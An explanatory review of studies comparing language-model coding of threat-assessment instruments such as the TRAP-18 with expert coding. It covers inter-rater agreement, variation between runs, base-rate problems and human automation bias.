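# Over-reliance on AI and cognitive bias when experts code threat assessments

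## What does a threat assessor code, and what can a machine do in that work?

Threat assessment means gathering and weighing information on whether a particular person may carry out targeted violence, so that someone can prevent it. Violence is targeted when the attacker chooses a person, place or group beforehand and plans the act. Spontaneous violence, such as a bar fight, calls for other methods. Police officers, psychologists, intelligence analysts and security staff do this work. Much of it consists of reading a long, untidy file and deciding whether it shows each warning sign on a fixed list. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can now produce a full set of these decisions in under two minutes. An expert who has seen the model's answers may not still reach her own, and a wrong answer can lead to surveillance of a harmless person or a failure to stop a planned attack.

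### From a file to a set of codes

The Behavioral Threat Analysis Center's *Threat Management Series* (2026), a US defence bulletin, separates assessment from management. Assessment means gathering information to analyse the risk that a "person of concern" poses. Management means devising, carrying out and revising strategies to reduce that risk. A team does both, with core members from law enforcement, security, mental health, legal, personnel and cyber departments, and others who join for a single case. A "risk owner", such as a commander or supervisor, has authority over the person of concern and answers for the outcome.

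A school case gives an idea of the material a threat assessor works with. *A Case Analysis of the Perpetrator of the Arapahoe High School Attack* (Allely, Tassin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the records of a Colorado pupil who had lost his post as captain of the debate team. A teacher overheard him telling his mother that he would kill the coach. A therapist reported that he was no threat to himself or others, and the school psychologist carried out a threat assessment and judged that he could safely return. In December 2013 he killed a fellow student at the school and then himself. The sheriff's office later released more than two thousand pages, and the records also include depositions, a review of the school's procedures and extracts from his journal. Classmates described him both as very sweet and as "honestly scary".

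Coding turns this material into something a team can discuss. For each factor on the list, the assessor decides whether the material shows it to be present or absent, or whether the answer is unknown. Allely and colleagues used the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18). The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy developed it for lone-actor terrorists, and professionals in at least seven countries use it. It has 18 items in two sets.

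Eight of them are proximal warning behaviours, things a person does as an attack draws nearer. "Pathway" covers research, planning and preparation for an attack. "Leakage" means telling a third party, such as an online audience, of an intent to do harm. The other ten are distal characteristics, which lie further back in the person's life. Examples are a major setback in study or career, and a personal grievance combined with outrage over the suffering of some group. Allely and colleagues found six of the eight warning behaviours and four of the ten distal characteristics in the Arapahoe records, though they already knew the outcome when they coded the case.

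Coding takes more judgement than the word "checklist" suggests. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) coded Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018. One warning behaviour, fixation, is an increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, accompanied by decline in social life or work. Bowers had put up 627 posts on the platform Gab in about ten months, most of them deeply antisemitic, but they noted no such decline. They coded fixation as present anyway and called decline a "usual" element. In *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (2025), Acklin, Topping and colleagues, including Meloy, tested ChatGPT-4o as a TRAP-18 coder. In the guide they wrote for it, decline "always" accompanies a pathological fixation, so a coder who followed it literally would have to code fixation as absent for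 Bowers. The 2026 reading seems sensible, but it means that the experts' judgement decides the code, rather than the written definition.

After coding, the assessor judges how serious and how close the danger is, and the team decides what to do. The TRAP-18 manual's rule of thumb is that any proximal warning behaviour calls for active management of the case, while distal characteristics alone call for monitoring. A single code can therefore change the recommendation. For example, if the only proximal warning behaviour in a file is pathway behaviour, such as buying equipment for an attack, and the assessor misses it, the rule would lead the team to monitor the person instead of actively managing the case.

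### Judgement or arithmetic

The TRAP-18 is a structured professional judgement (SPJ) instrument. The assessor codes a fixed list of risk factors and then makes the overall judgement personally, without a formula. Actuarial instruments instead add up points for each item and use a table to convert the total into a level or probability of risk. MHS, the TRAP-18's publisher, warns that the instrument has no norms, that users should not count indicators to determine a level of risk, and that the final judgement is "the sole domain of the threat assessor".

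Suppose two men each have four TRAP-18 items present, so a simple count rates them equally. The first has four distal characteristics: a grievance, a failed career, a mental disorder and no lasting relationship. The second has the first three and has also been studying the floor plan of a courthouse. An assessor using the instrument as intended would put the second man under active management that day.

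The best-known SPJ instrument for violence in general is the HCR-20, now in its third version (HCR-20V3). Minoudis, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3*, describe its 20 factors: ten on the person's history, five on recent functioning and five on how plans for the future are likely to go. Clinicians rate each factor as present, possibly or partially present, or not present. Researchers often recode these ratings as 2, 1 and 0 and add them up, which makes SPJ data look actuarial in journal articles. These totals are meant for statistical analysis, and assessors are not supposed to work from them.

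Vargen and Challacombe (2023), in *Violence risk assessment of Sovereign Citizens*, summed TRAP-18 codes for members of an American movement that regards nearly all government as illegitimate. Using only information from before the offence, they found an average total of 4.60 in violent cases and 2.27 in non-violent ones. A statistical model based on the total correctly classed 74% of the violent cases and 63.6% of the others. Most cases in their sample were violent, but where attacks are rare, the same rates would produce mostly false alarms. If ten people in a group of 1,000 were going to attack, a made-up figure that is not unfair to the model, it would flag about seven of them, along with about 360 people who would have hurt nobody.

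This rarity is one reason scholars of violent extremism have favoured structured professional judgement (SPJ) over formulas, according to *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review by Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025). The argument is incomplete, because rarity makes prediction hard for experts too. The review covered 20 studies published up to the end of 2021. Every study that related codes to violence did so after the outcome was known, so none tested whether an assessment made in advance forecasts an attack. There is better evidence that structure helps. Amman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements in which SPJ outperformed unstructured judgement. That comparison covers risk assessment broadly, and it doesn't show whether SPJ outperforms formulas.

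### How far trained people agree

To judge whether a machine codes well, we first need to know how well people do. The usual measure is kappa (κ), which shows how much coders agree beyond what chance would produce. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The case in the study by Acklin and colleagues shows how it works. "Mr Z" was a man in his sixties with a history of psychosis who, at the end of a bitter divorce, had emailed threats to bomb courthouses, universities and a medical centre. Two trained experts coded his file separately. On the ten distal characteristics their codes fell out like this:

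| | Expert 2: present | Expert 2: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: present | 3 | 1 |
| Expert 1: absent | 1 | 5 |

They agreed on eight items of ten, or 0.80. But each marked four items present and six absent, and two people handing out codes at random in those proportions would often agree as well. Both would say "present" 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time and both "absent" 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time, which makes 0.52 by luck alone. Kappa divides the agreement gained over luck by the most that anyone could have gained:

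κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 = 0.58

By convention, that κ counts as moderate agreement. With only ten items, changing the code on one can also shift κ a lot. If the second expert had also marked the item on failure to form lasting intimate relationships as present, κ would have been 0.80.

The experts coded that item differently even though they agreed on the facts. Mr Z had married and divorced four times. The first expert took this as a failure to form lasting bonds. The second coded the item absent because Mr Z had married four times, while noting that his relationships did not last. They also disagreed about whether he depended on a virtual community. One saw him as broadcasting emails in one direction, while the other saw him as using the internet to reach many targets. They agreed completely on the eight warning behaviours.

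In other studies, agreement between coders on the TRAP-18 ranges from excellent to very poor. Meloy and colleagues (2015) coded individual terrorists in Europe and reached a mean κ of 0.895, with no item below 0.69. Vargen and Challacombe used the intraclass correlation, a related measure on which 1 is also perfect. Their values ran from 0.20 to 0.63 when the two coders used everything known, including the offence and its aftermath, and from −0.19 to 0.60 when they used only what was known before the offence. The second range matters more for threat assessment, which aims to act before an offence. Agreement on the HCR-20V3's historical items was no better, at −0.09 to 0.47 with only pre-offence information. The two coders had found poor agreement in an early trial, so they discussed every difference and recorded a joint code.

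The source material probably explains much of the gap. Vargen and Challacombe worked from news reports, blogs and court papers, and in 39% of their 107 cases they could not code intimate relationships from what was known beforehand. Who did the coding also matters. Meloy, who led the 2015 study, developed the instrument and earns income from it. The review by Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found a similar difference for extremism instruments in general, with κ ranging from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings but from 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two studies of practitioners in the field.

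Acklin and colleagues reasonably took the senior expert's codes as the gold standard, but the other expert coded two of the ten distal items differently. A machine code that differs from the standard is therefore not always an error. Some machine codes are plainly wrong because they contradict the file or the item's definition, but others only reflect a different defensible reading.

### Three jobs for a machine

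A machine can enter this work at different points, and the point of entry decides how easily an expert can catch its mistakes.

A machine can propose item codes, as ChatGPT-4o did in the TRAP-18 study. Acklin and colleagues gave it a 2,430-word guide to the instrument and a 2,850-word anonymised file. It returned a code for each item, with evidence and a justification, and some of its codes differed from those of both experts. The experts had taken 3 hours and 2.5 hours to code the same file. This was an experiment on a single case, and no live decision depended on it. The term "machine coding" refers to codes of this sort, together with any justification. They are very useful to the expert because she can check each one against the file and the item's definition.

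A machine can also produce a risk score for the whole person. Valdivia and colleagues (2024), cited by Acklin and colleagues, studied one such instrument in the Basque Country, a 20-item scale for severe intimate partner violence that is meant to assist judges. Such a score is close to a conclusion. The user can check whether the inputs are right, but the instrument has already weighed them, and SPJ reserves that step for the user.

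The remaining job is flagging, in which software searches a stream of messages or reports and selects some for a person to read. The Swedish Defence Research Agency developed PRAT, a tool that looks for linguistic markers in what lone actors write online, some of them tied to TRAP-18 warning behaviours. A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, but she will usually recognise it once she reads the message. A miss is worse because, if nobody reads the messages the software didn't flag, no expert can disagree with its result.

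### Over-reliance and three biases

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. An assessor misled by an error she could not have detected is not over-relying. In one run on Mr Z's file, ChatGPT-4o marked a history of criminal violence as present where both experts had marked it absent. The file mentions an old arrest for assault. Under the guide's definition, the violence must be a means to an end, as in armed robbery, and a simple assault may not qualify. An assessor who had the file and the definition and still accepted "present" would be over-relying.

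Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It is one way over-reliance arises, and it can occur even when the machine is right. Allely and colleagues cite page 1407 of the sheriff's documents for the threat against the debate coach. An assessor who is given a machine's summary of a file that long may never read page 1407. If the summary omits the threat, she codes without it and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

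Assessors can show confirmation bias whether or not they use AI. It is the habit of seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Mr Z told FBI agents that he did not know how to make a bomb, but that he knew of the *Anarchist Cookbook* and could look. He had also posted a picture of a cruise missile, with a caption saying it was on its way to the court. An assessor who has already decided that he is a ranting, unhappy man will read both as bluster, while one who has decided that he is dangerous will read them as the beginnings of a plan.

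Anchoring occurs when the first value or answer a person sees influences their later judgement, and it can affect someone who had no opinion to begin with. The agents who interviewed Mr Z agreed among themselves that he was "not gonna hurt himself or anybody". If an assessor reads that line first, her rating of how worried the team should be starts at "not at all". She may well revise it upwards as she reads on, but people tend to adjust too little from a starting point. Seeing a machine's code before she opens the file could affect her rating in the same way.

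Acklin and colleagues hope that AI will reduce confirmation bias by bringing up facts that challenge the assessor's theory of the case, but they also warn coders against depending too much on its output. Both the hope and the warning apply when the AI codes an item "absent" and the assessor was about to code it "present". Confirmation bias would lead her to dismiss the AI's answer and automation bias would lead her to accept it, in both cases without rechecking the file.

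## How closely do machine codings match expert codings?

The most detailed published test used one man's file. In it, ChatGPT-4o gave the same codes as two trained experts on all eight TRAP-18 warning behaviours but agreed with them less on the ten distal characteristics. Most other comparisons in threat and violence assessment used invented cases. The closest parallel with newer models comes from psychiatry, where the best models did about as well as a typical early-career clinician. All of these studies compared machines with people, and none followed the cases forward to see who turned violent.

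### One file, two experts and a machine

Before the main test, Acklin and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT-4o could already describe the TRAP-18. It could do so in general terms but got the indicators wrong. They therefore gave it their guide, which defines all 18 items, before giving it the file on Mr Z. They also told it to rate a factor as absent unless the evidence for it was clear.

Two experts coded the same file. Expert 1 was Marvin Acklin, a senior forensic psychologist, and Expert 2 was Julia Kupper, a linguist who has used the TRAP-18 in casework and research. Both experts and the machine marked three warning behaviours as present (fixation, leakage and directly communicated threat) and the other five as absent, so κ was 1 for every pair of coders.

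That is a good result on what were mostly easy items. Mr Z had emailed his threats to the court and posted one on Instagram, which more or less settles leakage and directly communicated threat. According to the file he had no access to weapons and nobody had accused him of approaching a target, so a coder would struggle to find pathway behaviour. The distal characteristics were harder:

| Pair of coders | Distal items with the same code (of 10) | κ |
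|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Expert 1 and ChatGPT-4o | 8 | 0.62 |
| Expert 2 and ChatGPT-4o | 6 | 0.23 |
| Expert 1 and ChatGPT-4o, item 3 reworded | 7 | 0.48 |
| Expert 2 and ChatGPT-4o, item 3 reworded | 6 | 0.31 |

Both pairs agreed on eight items of ten, but κ was slightly higher for ChatGPT-4o and Expert 1 ("substantial" by the usual labels) than for the two experts ("moderate"), because κ corrects for chance agreement. Each expert marked four items present, while ChatGPT-4o marked six, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.48 for ChatGPT-4o and Expert 1, against 0.52 for the two experts. With less agreement expected by chance, the same eight matches give a higher κ: (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62. ChatGPT-4o scored better partly because it coded "present" more often than either expert, which is not in itself a strength.

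ChatGPT-4o also calculated the κ values itself. They are correct, as anyone can confirm from the published codes.

### The same file, five times over

Acklin and colleagues then gave ChatGPT-4o the same guide, file and instructions in five separate runs. On nine of the 18 items, all five runs and both experts gave the same code. The other nine came out like this, with P for present and A for absent:

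| Item | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | P | P | A | P | P | P | P |
| Identification | A | A | A | P | A | A | A |
| Last resort | A | A | A | A | A | P | A |
| Framed by an ideology | A | A | A | A | P | A | A |
| Failure to affiliate with a group (item 3) | A | A | P | P | P | P | P |
| Dependence on a virtual community (item 4) | A | P | A | P | A | P | P |
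| Changes in thinking and emotion (item 6) | A | A | P | P | P | P | P |
| Failure of sexually intimate bonds (item 7) | P | A | P | P | P | P | P |
| History of criminal violence (item 10) | A | A | A | P | A | A | A |

A version of κ for more than two coders put agreement across the five runs at 0.69 for the warning behaviours and 0.67 for the distal characteristics. Acklin and colleagues call this agreement substantial, which is the conventional label for values in this range. For both sets, any two runs gave the same code about 85% of the time. But only runs 3 and 5 matched the experts on all eight warning behaviours. Based on this small sample, a team that ran the model once would have had a three-in-five chance of getting at least one wrong.

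None of these errors would have changed what happened to Mr Z. Leakage and directly communicated threat were coded as present in every run, and under the manual's rule either one calls for active management. But if fixation were the only warning behaviour in a file, an error like the one in run 1 would leave the assessor with a recommendation to monitor. Run 4 overstated the danger by coding last resort, which means that a person believes he has no choice left and must act now. A team that took that code seriously might have sent officers to his door that evening.

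Repeating the coding is a good way to catch errors of this kind, because each appeared in only one run. A majority vote across the five runs would have matched the experts on all eight warning behaviours. But it would not have corrected items 3 and 6, which ChatGPT-4o coded as present in every run and both experts coded as absent. An assessor who treats consistency across runs as a sign of correctness would trust these codes most.

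ChatGPT-4o's coding of item 3 as "present" is a plain error. The guide defines the item as rejecting, or being rejected by, a radical or other group that the person at first wanted to join. Its justification was that nothing indicated Mr Z had successfully affiliated with an extremist group. By that logic, almost everyone would be coded "present". An expert who compared the justification with the definition would catch the mistake in seconds, which is the best argument for asking a machine to justify each code.

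Item 6 is less clear. The guide describes thinking that becomes more strident and absolute, and emotions that move from anger to contempt and then to disgust for an outgroup. ChatGPT-4o cited Mr Z's stridency and his contempt for the people he blamed. His emails did escalate over a few days, from a polite reminder to the court to a threat against "every Ivy League school". But the definition concerns someone who starts preaching a belief and despising those who don't share it, and Mr Z was mainly furious about his divorce. The experts' coding of "absent" seems better, but an assessor could defend ChatGPT-4o's. Acklin and colleagues think the item needs a more specific definition.

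### Rewording an item, and the temperature setting

Acklin and colleagues reworded item 3 in the guide, changing "failure to affiliate" to "rejection by" to remove what they saw as a double negative. In the next run, ChatGPT-4o coded the item as absent, as both experts had. Acklin and colleagues conclude that clarifying item content improved accuracy. It did for that item, but overall agreement with Expert 1 fell from eight items to seven, and κ fell from 0.62 to 0.48, because item 4 changed from absent to unknown and item 10 changed from absent to present.

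This can't fairly be attributed to the new wording, because items 4 and 10 also varied between runs when nothing had changed. Comparing one run before the change with one run after it can't separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation. Acklin and colleagues would have needed perhaps ten runs with each version.

They had tried to suppress this variation by writing in the prompt that they wanted "an output temperature setting of 0.0". Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The software divides the model's score for each candidate word by the temperature, T, and turns the results into probabilities. If "present" scores one point higher than "absent" and these are the only candidates, the probability of "present" is 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T)). This is 73% when T is 1, 88% when T is 0.5, and practically 100% as T approaches 0.

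Programmers who call a model through OpenAI's programming interface can set the temperature (T) in a separate field. Writing the setting in the prompt only adds text and doesn't change that field, so the runs very probably used ChatGPT's normal temperature. Acklin and colleagues concede that the model may not have applied the setting accurately. A temperature of zero would have made the codes more repeatable but not more correct. Every run could have repeated the output of run 1, which missed the fixation.

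### How much one case can bear

The study covers a single case that is unusual for the TRAP-18. The instrument is for people with an ideological motive, whereas Mr Z had a severe paranoid psychosis, some conspiracy theories and a grievance about his divorce. Acklin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the weaker agreement on the distal characteristics, several of which concern ideologies, groups and online communities. A committed extremist might have been easier to code, but that would need to be tested.

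Acklin conceived the study and was Expert 1, whose codes served as the gold standard, while Meloy, who owns the instrument, was a co-author. A panel of outside experts would have been a stronger standard, though even they might have disagreed badly about the same material. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated chatbot responses with a shared rubric, and their agreement was consistently poor. That was a different task, but a machine compared with only one of those psychiatrists might have looked accurate or inaccurate depending on which one the researchers picked.

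The file was also unusually easy to work with, because Kailey Topping, the second author, had already decided which facts mattered and compiled them into about six pages. In a real case, that selection is much of the work. The machine's time of under two minutes also excludes the time needed to write the guide, disguise the file and check 18 justifications, although a team could reuse the guide for later cases.

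The instruction to code unclear evidence as absent hides the need for further questions. If a threat assessor can't tell whether someone has started preparing an attack, she has a reason to find out more, and coding the behaviour as "unknown" would record that. The instruction may also have helped produce the agreement on the five absent warning behaviours, since it made the machine more likely to code them as absent, which was correct.

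Instructions like this can have large effects. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 combinations of model, wording and scoring method to 189 interviews. Telling the models to rate only the symptoms that people explicitly reported lowered the typical share of people flagged for depression by 27 percentage points. The effect appeared in ten of the eleven models. Someone who adds such a line to a prompt may not realise that they are also deciding how many people to flag.

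### Other tests in threat and violence assessment

*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment*, a paper for the 2026 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, describes a prototype from a follow-up project. The prototype codes the TRAP-18 indicators, justifies the codes, estimates a probability and drafts a narrative account of the risk. The abstract reports high consistency with human raters on the proximal warning behaviours and strong agreement across workflows that combine several models. It does not report high consistency with human raters on the distal characteristics, where ChatGPT-4o did worst. The abstract also refers to "expert-level reliability" in earlier research, which is an overstatement if it means Mr Z's case. Estimating a probability is a bigger departure from TRAP-18 coding. It requires data on how common each indicator is among people who attack and people who don't,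 which an instrument without norms doesn't provide.

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study on violence in general, had experts and language models assess the same fictional forensic cases with the HCR-20V3. The models consistently gave higher overall risk scores and agreed with one another more than the experts did. They emphasized history and other fixed factors and often recommended more intensive management, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation.

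The cases are fictional, so no later event can show whether the models or the clinicians were right. The models may have identified risks that clinicians dismissed out of sympathy. They may also all give too much weight to the past, which usually fills more of a file than the last few months do. If so, a clinician who consulted three models would get the same exaggeration three times and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

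Language models don't always err on the side of caution. In cybersecurity, a field far from violence, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior professionals on standard scenarios, and the models' average risk ratings were consistently lower. Because the direction of the bias can differ, a team has to measure it for its own model, instrument and kind of case before correcting for it.

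Models can score well when the task is broad. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on short cases about suicide, partner violence and substance misuse, built from participants' own experiences. Both models identified the type of risk every time. Their severity ratings matched the participants' own in 84% and 81% of cases (κ = 0.87 and 0.84). Ordinary κ can't be higher than the raw agreement, so these are presumably weighted values that give partial credit for near misses, and they aren't comparable with the 0.62 from Mr Z's case. The study also used participants' ratings of their own risk as the standard, rather than a trained assessor's coding of a file.

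Riedman's *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?* summarises the school-threat comparison with the most human assessors. For his doctoral dissertation, he had six language models rate the severity of six fictitious threats, based on 1,000 real ones, and compared their ratings with those of 245 law enforcement officers from an earlier study. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' mean, a difference that was not statistically significant, and varied less than the officers' ratings did.

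Riedman measured how close the models came to the officers' average, but he takes the result to mean that language models can approximate the accuracy of human threat assessments. With so few models and threats, a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. The threats were fictitious, so they had no true severity to compare with, and the true severity of real threats is often hard to establish too. K-12 Dive reports that in a study Riedman co-wrote, it was hard to tell whether a school shooting threat was real or a joke in 40% of cases.

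He also suggests that a model could be the sole assessor in rural or under-resourced schools that have no trained experts. Such schools may otherwise have only an untrained person's guess. But the comparison covered ratings of six tidy scenarios, while a school has to find out who made the threat, whether that person can get a gun and what their friends have heard. Relying on the model alone would also leave nobody on site who could notice a wrong rating.

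### A larger test, in psychiatry

The nearest parallel to TRAP-18 coding with newer models comes from German psychiatry. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 100 symptoms, each coded as present, absent or not assessable. An actor played three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. Ten models coded the symptoms from interview transcripts, 108 mostly early-career clinicians coded them from the recordings, and three experienced trainers agreed on reference codes.

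GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, getting 72% of codes right when the researchers took the majority of three runs. The clinicians averaged 68%, and GPT-5.1 ranked above 64% of them. Its lead was small in depression and schizophrenia and larger in mania, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All the top models did worse on schizophrenia, where GPT-5.1 got 60% right and the average clinician 58%.

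GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the average clinician but worse than the clinicians as a group. The clinicians' most common code was wrong on 69 of the 300 items (23%), while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84 (28%). The group comparison is probably more relevant to threat assessment teams, because they discuss cases together.

Clinicians and GPT-5.1 also made different kinds of mistakes. Clinicians tended to code a symptom as present or absent when the reference coding was "not assessable", while GPT-5.1 more often answered "not assessable" when the reference coding was "absent". This was partly because transcripts can't show a restless leg or a blank face, but GPT-5.1 also did it on items that could be coded from the words alone. This tendency might suit threat assessment, where a false "absent" can be dangerous, but the instruction that Acklin and colleagues used would have suppressed it.

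The model could help settle disagreements between clinicians because it made different mistakes than they did. Lenz and colleagues simulated 2,091 pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of items. For those items, they compared picking one clinician's code at random, using GPT-5.1's code, and using a board-certified clinician's code. Both the model and the certified clinicians did better than the random choice. The model did slightly better than the certified clinicians on depression and mania, but worse on schizophrenia. These results were calculated afterward, and no clinician saw the model's answer or had to decide whether to trust it.

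Lenz and colleagues also tested whether models code better when they have the manual. Adding definitions of the symptoms raised the two best models from 70% to 72%, but the average across all ten fell from 63% to 61%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67% to 62%. A guide that helps one model may therefore make another code worse, so a team that changes models should repeat its checks. The TRAP-18 study used ChatGPT-4o, which is already old, and published tests on threat assessment files do not yet cover the models of 2026.

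### Consistency and accuracy

Several of these studies count it as an advantage that models agree with each other, or with themselves, more than people do. A standard piece of statistics shows what that advantage is worth:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the ratings lie from the truth on average, and noise is how much they scatter around their own average. Suppose officers rate a threat correctly on average, with a scatter of 2 points. Their average squared error is 0² + 2² = 4. Models that rate it 2.5 points too high on average, with a scatter of 0.5, have an average squared error of 2.5² + 0.5² = 6.5, so they do worse despite being far more consistent. Riedman measured less noise in the models' ratings, and the HCR-20V3 pilot found both less noise and a possible bias. Neither study could calculate the total error, because that requires knowing the correct ratings.

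Lin's study of depression screening did have an outside standard, a questionnaire that the patients filled in themselves. Each of the 880 model raters gave scores that were consistent across symptoms, but this consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02). One explanation is that a model bases all its symptom scores on a single overall rating of the patient, whether that rating is right or wrong. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between patients explained only 10.5%.

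Two of Lin's models show how this can affect the people assessed. In typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking depressed people above others. But out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of over-rating added about 13 flagged people per 100. Riedman's threats were rated on a different scale, so that figure doesn't carry over, but it suggests that a difference "within one point" can matter a great deal when a cut-off decides who gets attention.

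Lin found that raters whose answers were stable across repeated runs, or across different wordings of the request, also tended to be more accurate. This is a tendency among raters and doesn't guarantee that a particular rater or code is accurate. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment (2025)*, four models scored simulated counselling sessions, and high reliability from run to run did not ensure closer agreement with an expert panel. An assessor should return to the file when a code is unstable, but she should not be much reassured when it is stable, as item 3 shows.

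### Why agreement with experts does not show that a coding predicts violence

A model that gave the same codes as a panel of experts on every file would predict violence exactly as well as the experts' codes do. Nobody knows how well experts' TRAP-18 codes predict violence, because the studies so far coded cases after the outcome was known. Because attacks are rare, this is hard to measure, and the results are likely to be disappointing.

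The share of flagged people who would attack depends on the base rate (how common attackers are among the people assessed), the sensitivity (the share of attackers the method flags) and the specificity (the share of harmless people it clears).

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

*The Contextual Imperative*, a preprint on language models in forensic risk assessment, puts this share below 30% even for high-performing models when 5% of people go on to offend. Threat assessors usually face far lower base rates. Riedman estimates that people make about 100,000 threats against American schools each year, and Education Next (2023) counts 145 school shootings in 2020–21. Many shootings follow no recorded threat, but even if a different one of these threats had preceded each shooting, the base rate would be only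 0.145%.

A method with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would do much better than the TRAP-18 totals did in the study of sovereign citizens. It would flag about 130 of the 145 future shooters, along with nearly 10,000 people who would not shoot anyone, so only 1.3% of its flags would be right. With 99% specificity, the figure would rise to about 12%. Such flags are a poor basis for locking someone up, but they are still useful for deciding which pupils to talk to, because a conversation is a small burden and people die when a shooter is missed.

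A high rate of agreement between a machine and an expert can prove little when shooters are this rare. If the two reached the same conclusion on 99% of the 100,000 threats, they would still differ on 1,000, and those could include all 145 shooters. A study with a few dozen files would probably contain no shooter, so its figure would measure agreement only on harmless people.

Acklin and colleagues write in their guide that the TRAP-18 is meant to help decide who should get attention first, not to predict, so nobody should read its codes as a forecast. But giving some people priority only makes sense if they are more likely to attack than the people who have to wait, and that is a testable claim about the future.

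A proper test would record the codes first and then count later violence. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) pooled studies that tested risk assessment tools against people's later offending. Acklin and colleagues say that such research should come next for machine codings. At the base rate above, a study would need to follow about 34,500 threats to observe 50 shootings. Teams also act on the people they worry about, and when they prevent violence, the data cannot distinguish a correct warning from a false alarm, however large the sample.

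## When does relying on a machine become over-reliance, and how often do experts do it in experiments?

In the comparisons so far, experts and machines coded the same material separately. An assessor who uses machine coding at work sees the machine's codes and has to decide which to accept. No published experiment seems to have tested threat assessors in that position, but researchers have tested doctors, army cadets and members of the public. Many participants accepted wrong advice, and in the most informative of these experiments they rejected correct advice even more often than they accepted wrong advice.

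### Reliance in numbers

Suppose an assessor codes 100 items as present or absent and gets 80 right on her own. A machine gets 85 right, and its errors are independent of hers. When they code separately, both are right on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the items and both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Because there are only two possible codes, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 71% of the items. The last column shows the same assessor with a weaker machine.

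| Out of 100 items | Machine right on 85 | Machine right on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 56 |
| Only the assessor right | 12 | 24 |
| Only the machine right | 17 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 6 |
| Same code when they work apart | 71 | 62 |
| Right if she always defers | 85 | 70 |

If she accepts every code from the better machine, her accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But she also accepts its 15 errors, and she over-relies on the machine for the 12 of those items that she would have coded correctly on her own. Accepting the machine's code is justified reliance on the 17 items that only the machine gets right. Keeping her own code on those items would be under-reliance, which means rejecting a machine's output when it is right and the person could have found that out.

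With the weaker machine, the same habit cuts her accuracy from 80% to 70%. In both cases her final codes match the machine's 100% of the time, so a supervisor who looks only at agreement can't tell whether the habit helps or hurts her accuracy. Override rates in deployed systems have the same weakness.

She and the better machine disagree on 29 items, and the machine is right on 17 of those, or 59%. She can do better than always deferring if she goes back to the file and settles more than 59% of the disputed items correctly. If she settles three-quarters of them correctly, she ends up with about 90 right out of 100. This assumes that she has her own code to compare with the machine's.

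Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a vague file is hard for both the assessor and the machine to code. If the assessor also miscoded 10 of the 15 items that the machine miscoded, the two would agree on 85 items instead of 71, though neither would be more accurate. Only five of the machine's errors would then produce disagreements.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. By that standard, an assessor who always accepts the 85%-accurate machine's codes isn't biased if the machine is more accurate than they are. The standard works well when all errors are equally serious. In threat assessment, however, missing one warning behaviour can move a case from active management to monitoring, and a few extra correct codes on distal characteristics wouldn't make up for that.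 It therefore makes more sense to judge reliance item by item.

### Errors of omission and commission

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two ways automation bias does harm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation.

If software searching a man's online posts fails to flag the one in which he names a date for an attack, an analyst who reads only flagged posts will miss it. This is an error of omission. An assessor makes an error of commission by acting on a machine's mistake, such as accepting its code that leakage is present, without looking at the post, when a pupil has only quoted a violent song lyric.

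A wrong "absent" falls between an error of commission and an error of omission. Accepting it is strictly an error of commission, because the machine has given an answer. But it has the effect of an omission, because the assessor stops looking and no action follows. One of ChatGPT-4o's five runs on Mr Z's file wrongly coded his fixation as absent.

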